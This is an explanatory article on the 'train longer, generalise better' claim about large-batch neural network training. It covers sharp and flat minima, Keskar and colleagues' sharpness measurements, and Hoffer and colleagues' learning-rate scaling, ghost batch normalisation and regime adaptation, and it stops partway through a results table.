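# Train longer, generalise better: longer training, flat minima and the evidence

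## What the claim says and the terms it uses

"Train longer, generalise better" is a claim about neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. A network learns in small steps. At each step, a computer takes a group of training examples, called a batch, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes on that batch. Large batches are useful because many processors can share the work of a single step, but they tend to produce networks that do worse on new data.

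Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, claimed that large-batch networks do worse on new data than small-batch networks because their weights go through fewer updates over the same number of passes through the training set. They also claimed that large-batch networks do as well as small-batch ones if they are trained for longer, until the number of updates matches.

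The reasoning behind this is a chain with four links:

1. More updates move the weights further from their starting values.
2. Further away lie flatter minima, meaning places where the training loss has bottomed out and small changes to the weights hardly raise it.
3. Flatter minima generalise better, meaning that networks there do better on new examples.
4. So training longer improves test accuracy and removes the large-batch gap.

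Hoffer and colleagues connect the distance the weights travel to the flatness of minima in one short passage, which they call an "informal argument". To reach a minimum of width *d*, the weights have to travel a distance of at least *d*, which takes about exp(*d*) updates. Taken literally, this means each extra unit of width requires 2.7 times as many updates. They acknowledge that they are assuming flat minima matter for generalisation. In the published NIPS reviews of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), one referee accepted that more updates move the weights further, but doubted that this "says anything about sharp vs flat".

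That doubt doesn't undermine the practical advice. Experiments can test whether training for the same number of updates closes the gap, and the gap could close even if flatness had nothing to do with it.

### Loss, gradients and updates

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Given an image, a network produces a probability for each class. The loss is a number for how bad that prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a network that puts 51% on the right answer has a loss of 0.67 on that image, and one that puts 99% on it has a loss of 0.01. The training loss is the average over all *N* training examples, for a given setting *w* of the weights:

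$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(w)$$

Accuracy is a cruder measure because it only counts how often the most probable class is the right one, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses "error" for the count of mistakes and "loss" for the smooth quantity that training reduces. This distinction matters because the loss can keep falling long after the error on the training set has reached zero.

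Test accuracy is accuracy on images not used in training. Many papers instead report validation accuracy, which is also measured on held-out images, but researchers may use those images to choose their settings.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Computing it over all 50,000 images for every small change would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a randomly chosen batch *B* and steps downhill:

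$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{n \in B_t} \nabla L_n(w_t)$$

Each use of this formula is one update, which many papers call a step or an iteration. The multiplier *η*, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. A learning-rate schedule is the rule for changing *η* during training, most often by starting high and cutting it at set points. Many of the experiments also use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

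The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but each batch's gradient differs from it by a random amount. Hoffer and colleagues derive that the variance of this noise is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, as long as the batch is a small part of the training set. Going from 128 images to 4,096 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of about 32. A large-batch run has less noisy gradients than a small-batch run and, for the same number of passes through the data, makes fewer updates. Much of the dispute over the large-batch gap is about which of these two differences causes it.

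### Minima and curvature

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. How steeply the loss rises around it is a matter of curvature, and the Hessian *H* records the curvature in every direction. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. For a small change *δ* to the weights,

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

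At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. Each eigenvalue *λ* of the Hessian gives the curvature along one direction, and moving a distance *r* in that direction raises the loss by about ½*λr*². With *r* = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if *λ* = 2, which is negligible, and by 1 if *λ* = 200, which is enough to ruin a well-trained classifier.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, call a minimum sharp when its Hessian has a significant number of large positive eigenvalues, and flat when it has many small ones. Researchers disagree about how to measure sharpness as a single number, as discussed in its own section below.

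Papers throughout this literature use the word "minimum" loosely, since training often does not end at one. The gradient is zero at an exact minimum, but *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the size of the full gradient hardly fell in experiments with the language model GPT-2, and rose in experiments on the large image collection ImageNet, while the networks were still improving. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely instead of settling at a point.

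Cross-entropy loss may have no minimum. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can sort without mistakes. Once such a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss again. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. In practice, then, "minimum" means the region where training ends, and "flat" describes the loss in that region.

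### Two meanings of "generalization gap"

Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean the drop in test accuracy when batch size increases, which reached 5% in their experiments. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase means the difference between training and test accuracy. They explicitly exclude that difference, which they attribute to the choice of network.

Suppose two networks both classify every training image correctly, but the small-batch one gets 93% of the test images right and the large-batch one 88%. Keskar and colleagues use "generalisation gap" for the 5-point difference between the two networks. In the other sense, each network has its own gap between training and test accuracy, which is 7 points for the small-batch network and 12 for the large-batch one. A network can have no training-test gap and still be useless. For example, one that guesses at random among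 ten classes scores about 10% on both training and test images. "Large-batch gap" is a safer name for the drop in test accuracy, but *Tula* (2026), on the cost of distributed training, still calls it the "generalisation gap".

Hoffer and colleagues' title reverses that of an earlier paper. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved upper limits on the training-test difference that loosen as the number of updates grows, and suggested that practitioners focus on shortening training. Hoffer and colleagues cited that paper as a theoretical recommendation that their results went against. The two papers conflict less directly than their titles suggest, because a limit that loosens with time does not prove that the difference itself grows, and the training-test difference alone does not determine test accuracy.

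### Updates and epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set. The number of updates in a run is the number of training examples, divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs. The batch sizes here, 128 and 4,096, are the ones Hoffer and colleagues compared on most of their networks. The 200 epochs are an illustrative round figure (sample commands in their published code train on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs).

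| 50,000 training images | Batch 128, 200 epochs | Batch 4,096, 200 epochs | Batch 4,096, 6,400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per epoch | 390.6 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Updates in total | 78,125 | about 2,441 | 78,125 |
| Uses of each image | 200 | 200 | 6,400 |
| Images processed | 10 million | 10 million | 320 million |

Actual counts differ slightly, because 4,096 goes into 50,000 twelve times with 848 images left over, and training code either drops the remainder or makes a small batch of it. The ratio matters more than the exact counts, and at equal epochs the large-batch run makes one update for every 32 in the small-batch run. To make as many updates, it needs 32 times the epochs and, since every epoch requires the same number of gradient calculations, 32 times the computation.

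The 6,400-epoch run need not take 32 times as long as the small-batch run. Shallue and colleagues point out that in an ideal parallel system, where processors lose no time communicating, training time depends only on the number of updates. With enough processors, the two runs would take the same time. But large batches were meant to make training faster, and here they would not. Another NIPS referee wrote that the need to train much longer with large batches "in a sense negates their purpose".

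A comparison of batch sizes needs a rule about what to hold equal, and the choice of rule strongly affects the result. Suppose the large batch is 32 times the size of the small one. Under an epoch budget, both runs make the same number of passes through the data, so the large batch can keep up only if each of its updates achieves 32 times as much. Under an update budget, both runs make the same number of updates, so the large batch processes 32 times as many images. Neither rule is neutral, and much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from using different rules.

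*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) raises the same problem about its own results. It compares SGD with Adam, another training method, across batch sizes at a fixed number of training samples. Smaller batches therefore take more steps, so the number of steps may be a hidden cause of the results.

### Three meanings of "longer"

The explanation given by Hoffer and colleagues requires **more updates**, because in their account updates move the weights away from their initial values.

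Training longer can mean training for **more epochs**. With a fixed batch size and training set, more epochs also means more updates, but changing the batch size changes the number of updates per epoch. In the table, the 6,400-epoch run has no more updates than the small-batch run but 32 times as many epochs, so its network has been trained on each image 32 times as often. If it does well, the reason could be the number of updates or the extra exposure to each image.

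In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a different setting. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Every run had 640 updates.

| Training examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
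| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| about 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| about 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The runs in the top two rows had the same number of updates, the same batch size and the same number of examples processed. They differed only in whether the model went over a small set eight times or a large set once. Repetition scored about 13 points higher on both tests, but on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, the single pass scored higher, with 75.2% against 72.6%. Equal numbers of updates can therefore lead to different outcomes, even at the same batch size. However, further training of a language model is very different from training an image classifier from scratch, so these numbers do not show that exposure explains the 2017 results.

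**More time after the training loss has stopped falling.** "Stopped" often means only that the loss curve looks level on a plot. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) call the period after training error first reaches zero the terminal phase of training. The loss keeps falling slowly towards zero during this phase.

Soudry and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% at epoch 400, then to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 between epochs 400 and 4,000. The later drop in error is a very small improvement for ten times the training, and it comes from a single run. Validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end, so using it to decide when to stop would have produced a worse classifier.

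The argument with Keskar and colleagues begins with this last sense of "longer". They trained their networks without any budget until the loss stopped improving, and the large-batch gap remained. But waiting for the loss to level off does not equalise the number of updates between large and small batches, so their result does not refute "train longer".

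## The large-batch gap and the first evidence about sharp minima

Practitioners had noticed the large-batch gap long before 2016. Keskar and colleagues investigated its cause and concluded that large batches lead to sharp minima. "Train longer, generalise better" responds to their paper by attributing the gap to too few updates. Much of Keskar and colleagues' evidence fits either explanation about equally well, because a larger batch usually meant both less gradient noise and fewer updates.

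### Six networks, two batch sizes

Keskar and colleagues trained six classification networks. F1 and F2 are fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. F1 classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and F2 sorts speech from TIMIT into 1,973 classes. The other four are convolutional networks, a standard design for images. C1, which is shallow, and C2, which is deep, classify images from CIFAR-10. C3 and C4 repeat the two designs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

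They trained each network with batches of 256 and with batches of 10% of the training set. The optimiser was Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They ran each setting five times from different random starting weights, and each run continued until the loss stopped improving.

| Network | Data | Large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Difference (points) |
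|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 6,000 | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 |
| F2 | TIMIT | about 72,000 | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 |

Small batches gave higher test accuracy in all six cases. Average training accuracy was always above 98%, so the large-batch networks had learned their training sets. Their test accuracy did not peak and then decline as training went on, as it does in the usual kind of overfitting, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

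Keskar and colleagues listed five possible causes, which they credited to a conversation with Yann LeCun. One was that good generalisation needs some minimum number of updates, and large-batch runs make too few. Hoffer and colleagues argued something similar a year later. Keskar and colleagues thought their data favoured two other causes: that large-batch training converges to the minimum nearest its starting point, and that small and large batches reach different kinds of minima.

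### How they measured sharpness

Finding the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation for networks of this size, so Keskar and colleagues instead measured how high the loss can get very close to the solution.

1. Take the trained weights *w* and their training loss *L(w)*.
2. Put a small box around *w*. Weight number *i* may move up or down by at most *ε*(|*w<sub>i</sub>*| + 1). With *ε* = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 may move by 0.00105 and a weight of 2 by 0.003.
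3. Search the box for the highest loss, using ten iterations of an optimiser that respects the limits on each weight.
4. Divide the rise in loss by 1 + *L(w)* and multiply by 100.

$$\text{sharpness} = 100 \times \frac{\max_{y \in \text{box}} L(w+y) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

For C2, the small-batch solutions averaged 8.68 and the large-batch solutions 925.32. With a training loss near zero, these scores mean that the worst point in the box raised the loss by about 0.09 for the small-batch solutions and 9.3 for the large-batch ones. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so changing each weight by about a thousandth could make the large-batch network far worse than guessing.

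| Network | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.23 | 205.14 | 167 |
| F2 | 1.39 | 310.64 | 223 |
| C1 | 28.58 | 707.23 | 25 |
| C2 | 8.68 | 925.32 | 107 |
| C3 | 29.85 | 258.75 | 9 |
| C4 | 12.83 | 421.84 | 33 |

A worst-case score can mislead if the loss is steep in only a few directions, so Keskar and colleagues repeated the search within 100 randomly chosen directions. The C2 scores fell to 0.95 and 25.09, still a 26-fold difference.

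Within every network, the sharper solutions did worse on test data. Across networks, though, a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. F1's sharpness score rose 167-fold and its accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while C3's score rose 9-fold and its accuracy fell by 3.13 points. F1 was trained on MNIST, which is easy enough to leave little accuracy to lose, but the mismatch remains when we compare the proportional rise in errors. Errors rose 11% for F1 and 14% for C1, whose sharpness rose much less. Six networks are too few to establish whether larger rises in sharpness generally come with larger losses of accuracy.

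More recent work supports the basic pattern, within limits. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) found that sharpness tracked the generalisation gap across batch sizes on two networks. Across optimisers, however, the raw Hessian statistics depended on the coordinates used to describe the weights.

Keskar and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution, and the large-batch one sat in a much narrower dip. This evidence was fragile. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, first saw the same pattern when they plotted a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one, but the small-batch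 one still generalised better.

The size of the weights had changed. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs using their mean and spread over the batch, so the size of the weights hardly affects the predictions. Weight size does affect the plot, because a nudge of fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones. The small-batch run made more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrank its weights more often. When Li and colleagues scaled each nudge to the size of the weights, the large-batch solutions were again the sharper ones, "although not dramatically so".

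The same problem may inflate Keskar and colleagues' scores. All six of their networks used batch normalisation, and because of the "+ 1" in their box, its size barely changes with the weights when these are much smaller than one. If their small-batch runs ended with larger weights, those solutions would score as flatter for that reason alone. The hundredfold ratios are therefore weaker evidence than they look, though small-batch solutions still looked flatter after Li and colleagues' correction.

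### Noise as the cause

Keskar and colleagues attributed small batches' tendency to avoid sharp minima to gradient noise. A noisy update can push the weights out of a narrow basin, and they keep moving until they reach one too wide for the noise to push them out. A large batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the weights stay in whatever basin they first enter.

In support, they reported that both kinds of run had similar sharpness near the start of training, while the loss was high. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch runs, while in the small-batch runs it held roughly steady and then dropped. They also trained F2 and C1 at a range of batch sizes for 100 epochs each. Test accuracy fell sharply past a batch size of about 15,000 for F2 and 500 for C1. They took these thresholds as the points where noise became too weak to push the weights out of sharp basins. But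 a shortage of updates would also lower accuracy, and with the number of epochs fixed, C1 makes 10,000 updates at a batch size of 500 and only 1,000 at 5,000.

The warm-start experiment has the same ambiguity. Keskar and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 0.25% of the training set and saved the weights after every epoch. They then ran 100 epochs of large-batch training from each saved point. Starting from the first few points brought no benefit, and the solutions were as sharp as before. Runs from later points reached accuracy comparable to small-batch training, and their solutions were less sharp. Keskar and colleagues concluded that noise matters early on, during exploration, and that large batches can complete the training once the weights are in a flat region.

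The number of updates could also explain the result. A batch of 0.25% of the training set gives 400 updates per epoch, and a batch of 10% gives ten. The large-batch run of 100 epochs therefore makes 1,000 updates, as many as the small-batch run makes in two and a half epochs. A warm start from epoch 50 comes with 20,000 updates already done. The experiment shows that an early phase of small-batch training is enough to rescue a large-batch run, but it cannot separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the number of updates.

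Small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times further from the starting weights than large-batch ones. Keskar and colleagues mentioned this in a single sentence and admitted that it was unclear why staying close to the start should be harmful in itself. They proposed sharpness as the explanation. Hoffer and colleagues based their own account on the "briefly noted" distance. Large-batch training makes fewer updates, which could produce much of the difference without any effect from noise, since Adam limits how far each weight moves in one update to roughly the learning rate.

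Separating the effect of noise from the effect of the number of updates requires runs with equal numbers of updates. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) makes this comparison with a small convolutional network and 1,000 MNIST images. Runs with batch sizes of 10 and 512 used the same learning rate and number of updates, and the large-batch run still ended at a point with larger Hessian eigenvalues. The problem is tiny and the result concerns only curvature, but it is evidence against the idea that large-batch solutions are sharp merely because training was too short.

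*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also suggests that noise lowers sharpness directly. It tracks sharpness, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, until it settles. At the same learning rate, sharpness in a fully connected network settled at about 208 with the full training set as one batch, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered the level from about 202 to about 131. More updates should not remove these differences, because sharpness had already stopped changing. The reductions of 8% and 35% are far smaller than a factor of a hundred, though the two measures of sharpness are not on the same scale.

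There is less evidence that the weights escape from one basin into another. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian* reports a second experiment, in which a plain image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 updates with batches of 1,000, then for 25,000 more with batches of 32. The loss jumped at the switch, as it might if the weights were leaving a basin, and test accuracy ended about one point higher. But the loss showed no barrier along the straight line between the weights at the end of each phase, so by that test both solutions were in the same basin.

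This does not prove that separately started runs share a basin, because the second stage began where the first ended. It was deliberately started there because swapping two units within a layer changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so a barrier between two separate runs might reflect only a different ordering of the units.

### Large batches that caught up and stayed sharp

Keskar and colleagues' own attempts to close the large-batch gap suggest that closing it does not require flatter minima, although it should if sharp minima cause the gap.

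They first tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They flipped the images horizontally, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their size. They used the same augmentation for both batch sizes.

| Network | Test accuracy, small batch, augmented | Test accuracy, large batch, augmented | Large-batch sharpness before | Large-batch sharpness after |
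|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 83.63% | 82.50% | 707.23 | 231.77 |
| C2 | 89.82% | 90.26% | 925.32 | 468.65 |
| C3 | 54.55% | 53.03% | 258.75 | 103.68 |
| C4 | 63.05% | 65.88% | 421.84 | 271.06 |

C2 performed about as well with large batches as with small ones, since the large-batch lead of 0.44 points is well within the variation between runs. C4 did almost three points better with large batches. C1 and C3 still did worse with large batches, by 1.1 and 1.5 points, so Shallue and colleagues overstate the result a little when they say augmentation eliminated the difference.

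A defender of the sharpness account can reply that sharpness fell by between a third and two thirds as accuracy rose. Judging this reply requires the sharpness scores for the augmented small-batch solutions, which Keskar and colleagues left out for lack of space and because they resembled the earlier ones. If the resemblance was close, the large-batch C2 network was about 50 times as sharp as a small-batch network whose test accuracy was no higher. On C4, augmentation added eight points to the large-batch result and nothing to the small-batch one, which makes the large-batch network's three-point lead hard to interpret.

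Their second remedy, conservative training, takes three Adam steps on each batch, with a penalty for moving away from the weights the optimiser had when the batch arrived. Large-batch accuracy improved on five of the six networks. On C4 it rose from 57.81% to 62.51%, close to the small-batch 63.08%, while sharpness fell only from 421.84 to 354.94. F2 is harder to reconcile with the sharpness explanation, because accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94% while sharpness tripled, from 310.64 to 928.40. Conservative training also triples the number of weight updates per batch, so it would also be a natural remedy if the large-batch gap came from too few updates.

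Keskar and colleagues reported these results as a partial failure because the minima remained sharp. Judged by test accuracy, the results look more like a partial success, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that sharpness, as Keskar and colleagues measured it, causes the gap.

### Learning rate, normalisation and stopping

Shallue and colleagues also criticise the original comparison. Keskar and colleagues kept the same learning rate for both batch sizes. A less noisy gradient can often support larger steps, so a rate that suits batches of 256 may be too timid for batches of 5,000. Without a separate search for each batch size, some of the gap may come from a poor setting. (Their further complaint, that the paper compares only two batch sizes per data set, overlooks the sweeps on F2 and C1.)

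Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison between small and large batches. Keskar and colleagues presumably computed its statistics over the whole batch, which would be 256 examples in one case and thousands in the other, so the two runs would have minimised slightly different training losses. Hoffer and colleagues found that computing the statistics on small parts of a large batch, which they call ghost batch normalisation, substantially reduced the test error without extra updates.

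The stopping rule is also doubtful, because Shallue and colleagues found that large-batch runs can need thousands of epochs before performance stops improving, even on MNIST.

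## The experiment that gave large batches as many updates

Hoffer and colleagues tried to remove the large-batch gap in stages. They first trained each network with small and large batches for the same number of epochs, using the schedule from the work that introduced the network. They then made three cumulative changes to the large-batch run: they raised the learning rate, changed how batch normalisation computes its statistics, and lengthened the schedule until the run had as many updates as the small-batch one.

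The experiment used seven networks. Three came from Keskar and colleagues: F1 on MNIST, C1 on CIFAR-10 and C3 on CIFAR-100. The others were newer or larger designs: ResNet-44 and VGG on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and AlexNet on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The small batch was 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet) and the large batch was 4,096. A further AlexNet experiment used a batch of 8,192.

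The experiment used SGD with momentum, where Keskar and colleagues had used Adam, and the networks performed much better. C1 reached 87.80% with small batches, against 80.04% in the earlier experiments, and even its untreated large-batch version scored 83.95%. Large batches still did worse than small ones, so the gap isn't specific to Adam or to badly trained networks.

The order of the changes follows from the paper's model of early training as a random walk, in which distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. The first two changes should make a large-batch update move the weights about as much as a small-batch update does. The third increases the number of large-batch updates to match the number in small-batch training.

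### Raising the learning rate with the square root of batch size

Averaging the gradients of *M* independent examples divides their covariance by *M*, and multiplying the average by the learning rate *η* multiplies the covariance by *η*². If *g<sub>n</sub>* is the gradient on example *n*, the covariance of the update is therefore

$$\mathrm{cov}(\Delta w) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{M}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^{\top}\right)$$

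The part in brackets does not depend on batch size. To keep the covariance the same when *M* changes, *η*²/*M* has to stay the same, so the learning rate must grow with the square root of the batch size:

$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \sqrt{\frac{M_{\text{large}}}{M_{\text{small}}}}\;\eta_{\text{small}}$$

Raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 multiplies the learning rate by √32, or about 5.7, so a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.57. The factor is 4 for the Wide ResNet and 8 for AlexNet at 8,192. The formula assumes that the batch is a small part of the training set. A batch of 4,096 is 8% of CIFAR-10, and the more exact expression in Hoffer and colleagues' appendix lowers the covariance by the same 8%, which hardly matters.

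The higher learning rate also multiplies the average step, the part of the update that reliably goes downhill, by 5.7. Hoffer and colleagues considered this harmless because the average step is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. To check, they left the learning rate alone and instead multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with a mean of 1 and a variance that grows with batch size. This adds noise without changing the average step. Making a batch of 2,048 as noisy as one of 128 requires a variance of about 15, which reverses the sign of the gradient for roughly two in five examples. This crude method performed about as well as the higher learning rate, so they kept the higher rate because it was simpler.

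That result supports Keskar and colleagues more than Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge. The extra noise helped as much as a higher learning rate, even though it changed neither the average step nor the number of updates. It should not have helped that much if too few updates were the whole problem. However, the evidence is one comparison at one batch size, and other kinds of noise did not help much. Hoffer and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off units, and label noise, which randomly changes the correct answers. They think these methods did less well because they change the pattern of the noise's covariance as well as its size.

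Both the higher learning rate and the added noise made training diverge at the start unless the size of the gradients was limited for the first few updates.

The derivation doesn't show that equal covariance leads to equal accuracy. *AdaScale SGD* (2020) calls the case for preserving covariance "poorly justified" and cites several papers in which the square-root rule made models worse. The rule also matches the noise of a single update, so it suits training for a fixed number of updates better than training for a fixed number of epochs. Alex Krizhevsky, who proposed the rule in 2014, used a linear one because it worked better, while Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10.

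The square-root rule has since come back for language models. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes its return to Adam, because researchers have found that square-root scaling works better with that optimiser. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) repeat the covariance argument almost line for line and use the rule to adjust learning rates when the batch size changes by up to a factor of four. They consider it safer than linear scaling for very large jumps in batch size.

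There may be no single correct rule for adjusting an optimiser's settings to batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested hundreds of candidate rules for Muon, a recent optimiser. On an image task, square-root scaling came within 0.006 of the loss they got by retuning everything. In language modelling, it did worse than leaving the settings alone once batches reached a million tokens (pieces of text). Their analysis of a simplified loss suggests this is because the right exponent varies by direction, from about one half (square-root scaling) where curvature is low relative to noise towards one (linear scaling) where it is high.

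They then looked for this effect in a real language model. Partway through training they raised the batch size 16-fold, scaled the learning rate by the square root of that factor, and compared the loss with that of a run that kept its small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the difference in loss over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the difference by at most 3%. Scaling the learning rate by a single multiplier therefore seems to leave a large-batch run with too little progress in a few sharp directions. These experiments measure how fast the loss falls, and the image task used fresh examples throughout to exclude generalisation effects, so they don't explain the 2017 generalisation gap. They do suggest that scaling the learning rate doesn't guarantee a fair comparison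 between batch sizes.

### Ghost batch normalisation

Batch normalisation uses the images in each batch to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each feature inside the network. With 128 images these estimates are rough, so the network's output for an image depends a little on which other images share its batch. With 4,096 images the estimates are close to exact, and most of that randomness disappears.

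In *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023) calculate the size of the effect for a fully connected layer whose features are normally distributed. When the mean is computed from *n* examples, its error has a variance of 1/*n* times the feature's own variance. The typical error is therefore 0.088 standard deviations for 128 examples and 0.016 for 4,096.

Ghost batch normalisation brings the rough estimates back. With a batch of 4,096 and a ghost batch of 128, which is the size Hoffer and colleagues used, it works like this:

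1. Split the batch into 32 ghost batches of 128 images.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every feature separately in each ghost batch.
3. Normalise each image with the statistics of its own ghost batch. Then apply the scale and shift that the network has learned, which are the same for all ghost batches.
4. Add the 32 sets of statistics to a running average, with weights that shrink geometrically from one ghost batch to the next.
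5. Compute the gradient from all 4,096 images and make one update.

At test time there are no ghost batches, and the network uses the running averages for every image. The fourth step matters because software frameworks usually gave each part of the batch equal weight, which Hoffer and colleagues found made generalisation worse.

Ghost batch normalisation may also happen by accident. When several processors share a batch, each often normalises only its own portion to reduce communication between them. Hoffer and colleagues wrote that practitioners already knew this helped, but they were not aware of any publication reporting it.

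Hoffer and colleagues say little about why noisy statistics should help. In the published reviews of their paper, one referee asked for a justification and suspected "a failing of Batch Norm rather than SGD". Another guessed that the noise acts as a regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting its training set too closely.

Later work supports the second guess. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, applied the method to batches of at most 128, which are too small to have the large-batch problem. Accuracy rose by 5.8% on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, and by 0.84% on CIFAR-100. It did not rise on SVHN, a set of house-number images on which the network already scored 98.79% and hardly overfitted.

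Kosson and colleagues separated the effect of the noise from that of the normalisation. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with a batch of 256 scored 77.10% with ordinary batch normalisation and 78.20% with ghost batches of 16. When they normalised over the full batch and injected the noise of a ghost batch of 16 separately, the score rose to 78.84%. Small ghost batches also do some harm, because each image has a large influence on the statistics used to normalise it during training and none at test time. On ImageNet, this harm outweighed the benefit with ghost batches of 16, which lowered a ResNet-50's score from 77.43% to 76.90%. Ghost batches of 64 barely changed the score.

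So the method is partly a general-purpose regulariser, but for most of the networks it did not give Hoffer and colleagues' large-batch runs a benefit that the small-batch runs lacked. A ghost batch of 128 makes the large-batch run's statistics as noisy as those of a small-batch run at 128. The exception is the Wide ResNet, whose small batch was 256, so its large-batch version had somewhat noisier statistics than its baseline.

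### Regime adaptation

The third change is the one in the paper's title. A training schedule consists of phases, each with its own learning rate, and regime adaptation multiplies the length of every phase by the ratio of the batch sizes:

$$e_{\text{large}} = \frac{M_{\text{large}}}{M_{\text{small}}}\; e_{\text{small}}$$

where *e* is the length of a phase in epochs. An example schedule in the code that Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry published starts at a learning rate of 0.01 and cuts it to 0.001 at epoch 15. For a batch 32 times as large, the cut comes at epoch 480. On CIFAR-10, both runs have then made about 5,860 updates. With the square-root rule, the large-batch run makes them at 0.057 and drops to 0.0057.

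Hoffer and colleagues came to this partly through an observation about when to cut the learning rate. Practitioners usually cut it once validation error stops falling, because they fear that further training will only overfit. Hoffer and colleagues left the rate unchanged, and training error kept falling while validation error stayed flat. When they did cut the rate, validation error dropped sharply, and the final network was substantially more accurate than one whose rate was cut earlier. They suggested using the distance from the starting weights, instead of validation error, to decide when to cut the rate.

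If this holds generally, a flat validation curve at a high learning rate is a poor sign that training has finished. But they didn't report how final accuracy varied with the length of the flat stretch, so the size of the effect is unclear. The main experiment doesn't show it either, because regime adaptation lengthens every phase by the same factor and its gains could come from any of them. Their explanation requires the gains to come from the first phase, when the learning rate is high, and lengthening only that phase would have tested this directly.

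### Results

ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 reached 92.83% accuracy with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. A higher learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, and adding ghost batch normalisation raised it to 90.50%. With as many updates as the small-batch run, it reached 93.07%.

In the table, each of the last three columns includes the changes in the columns before it. All figures are accuracy on held-out images.

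| Network | Data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
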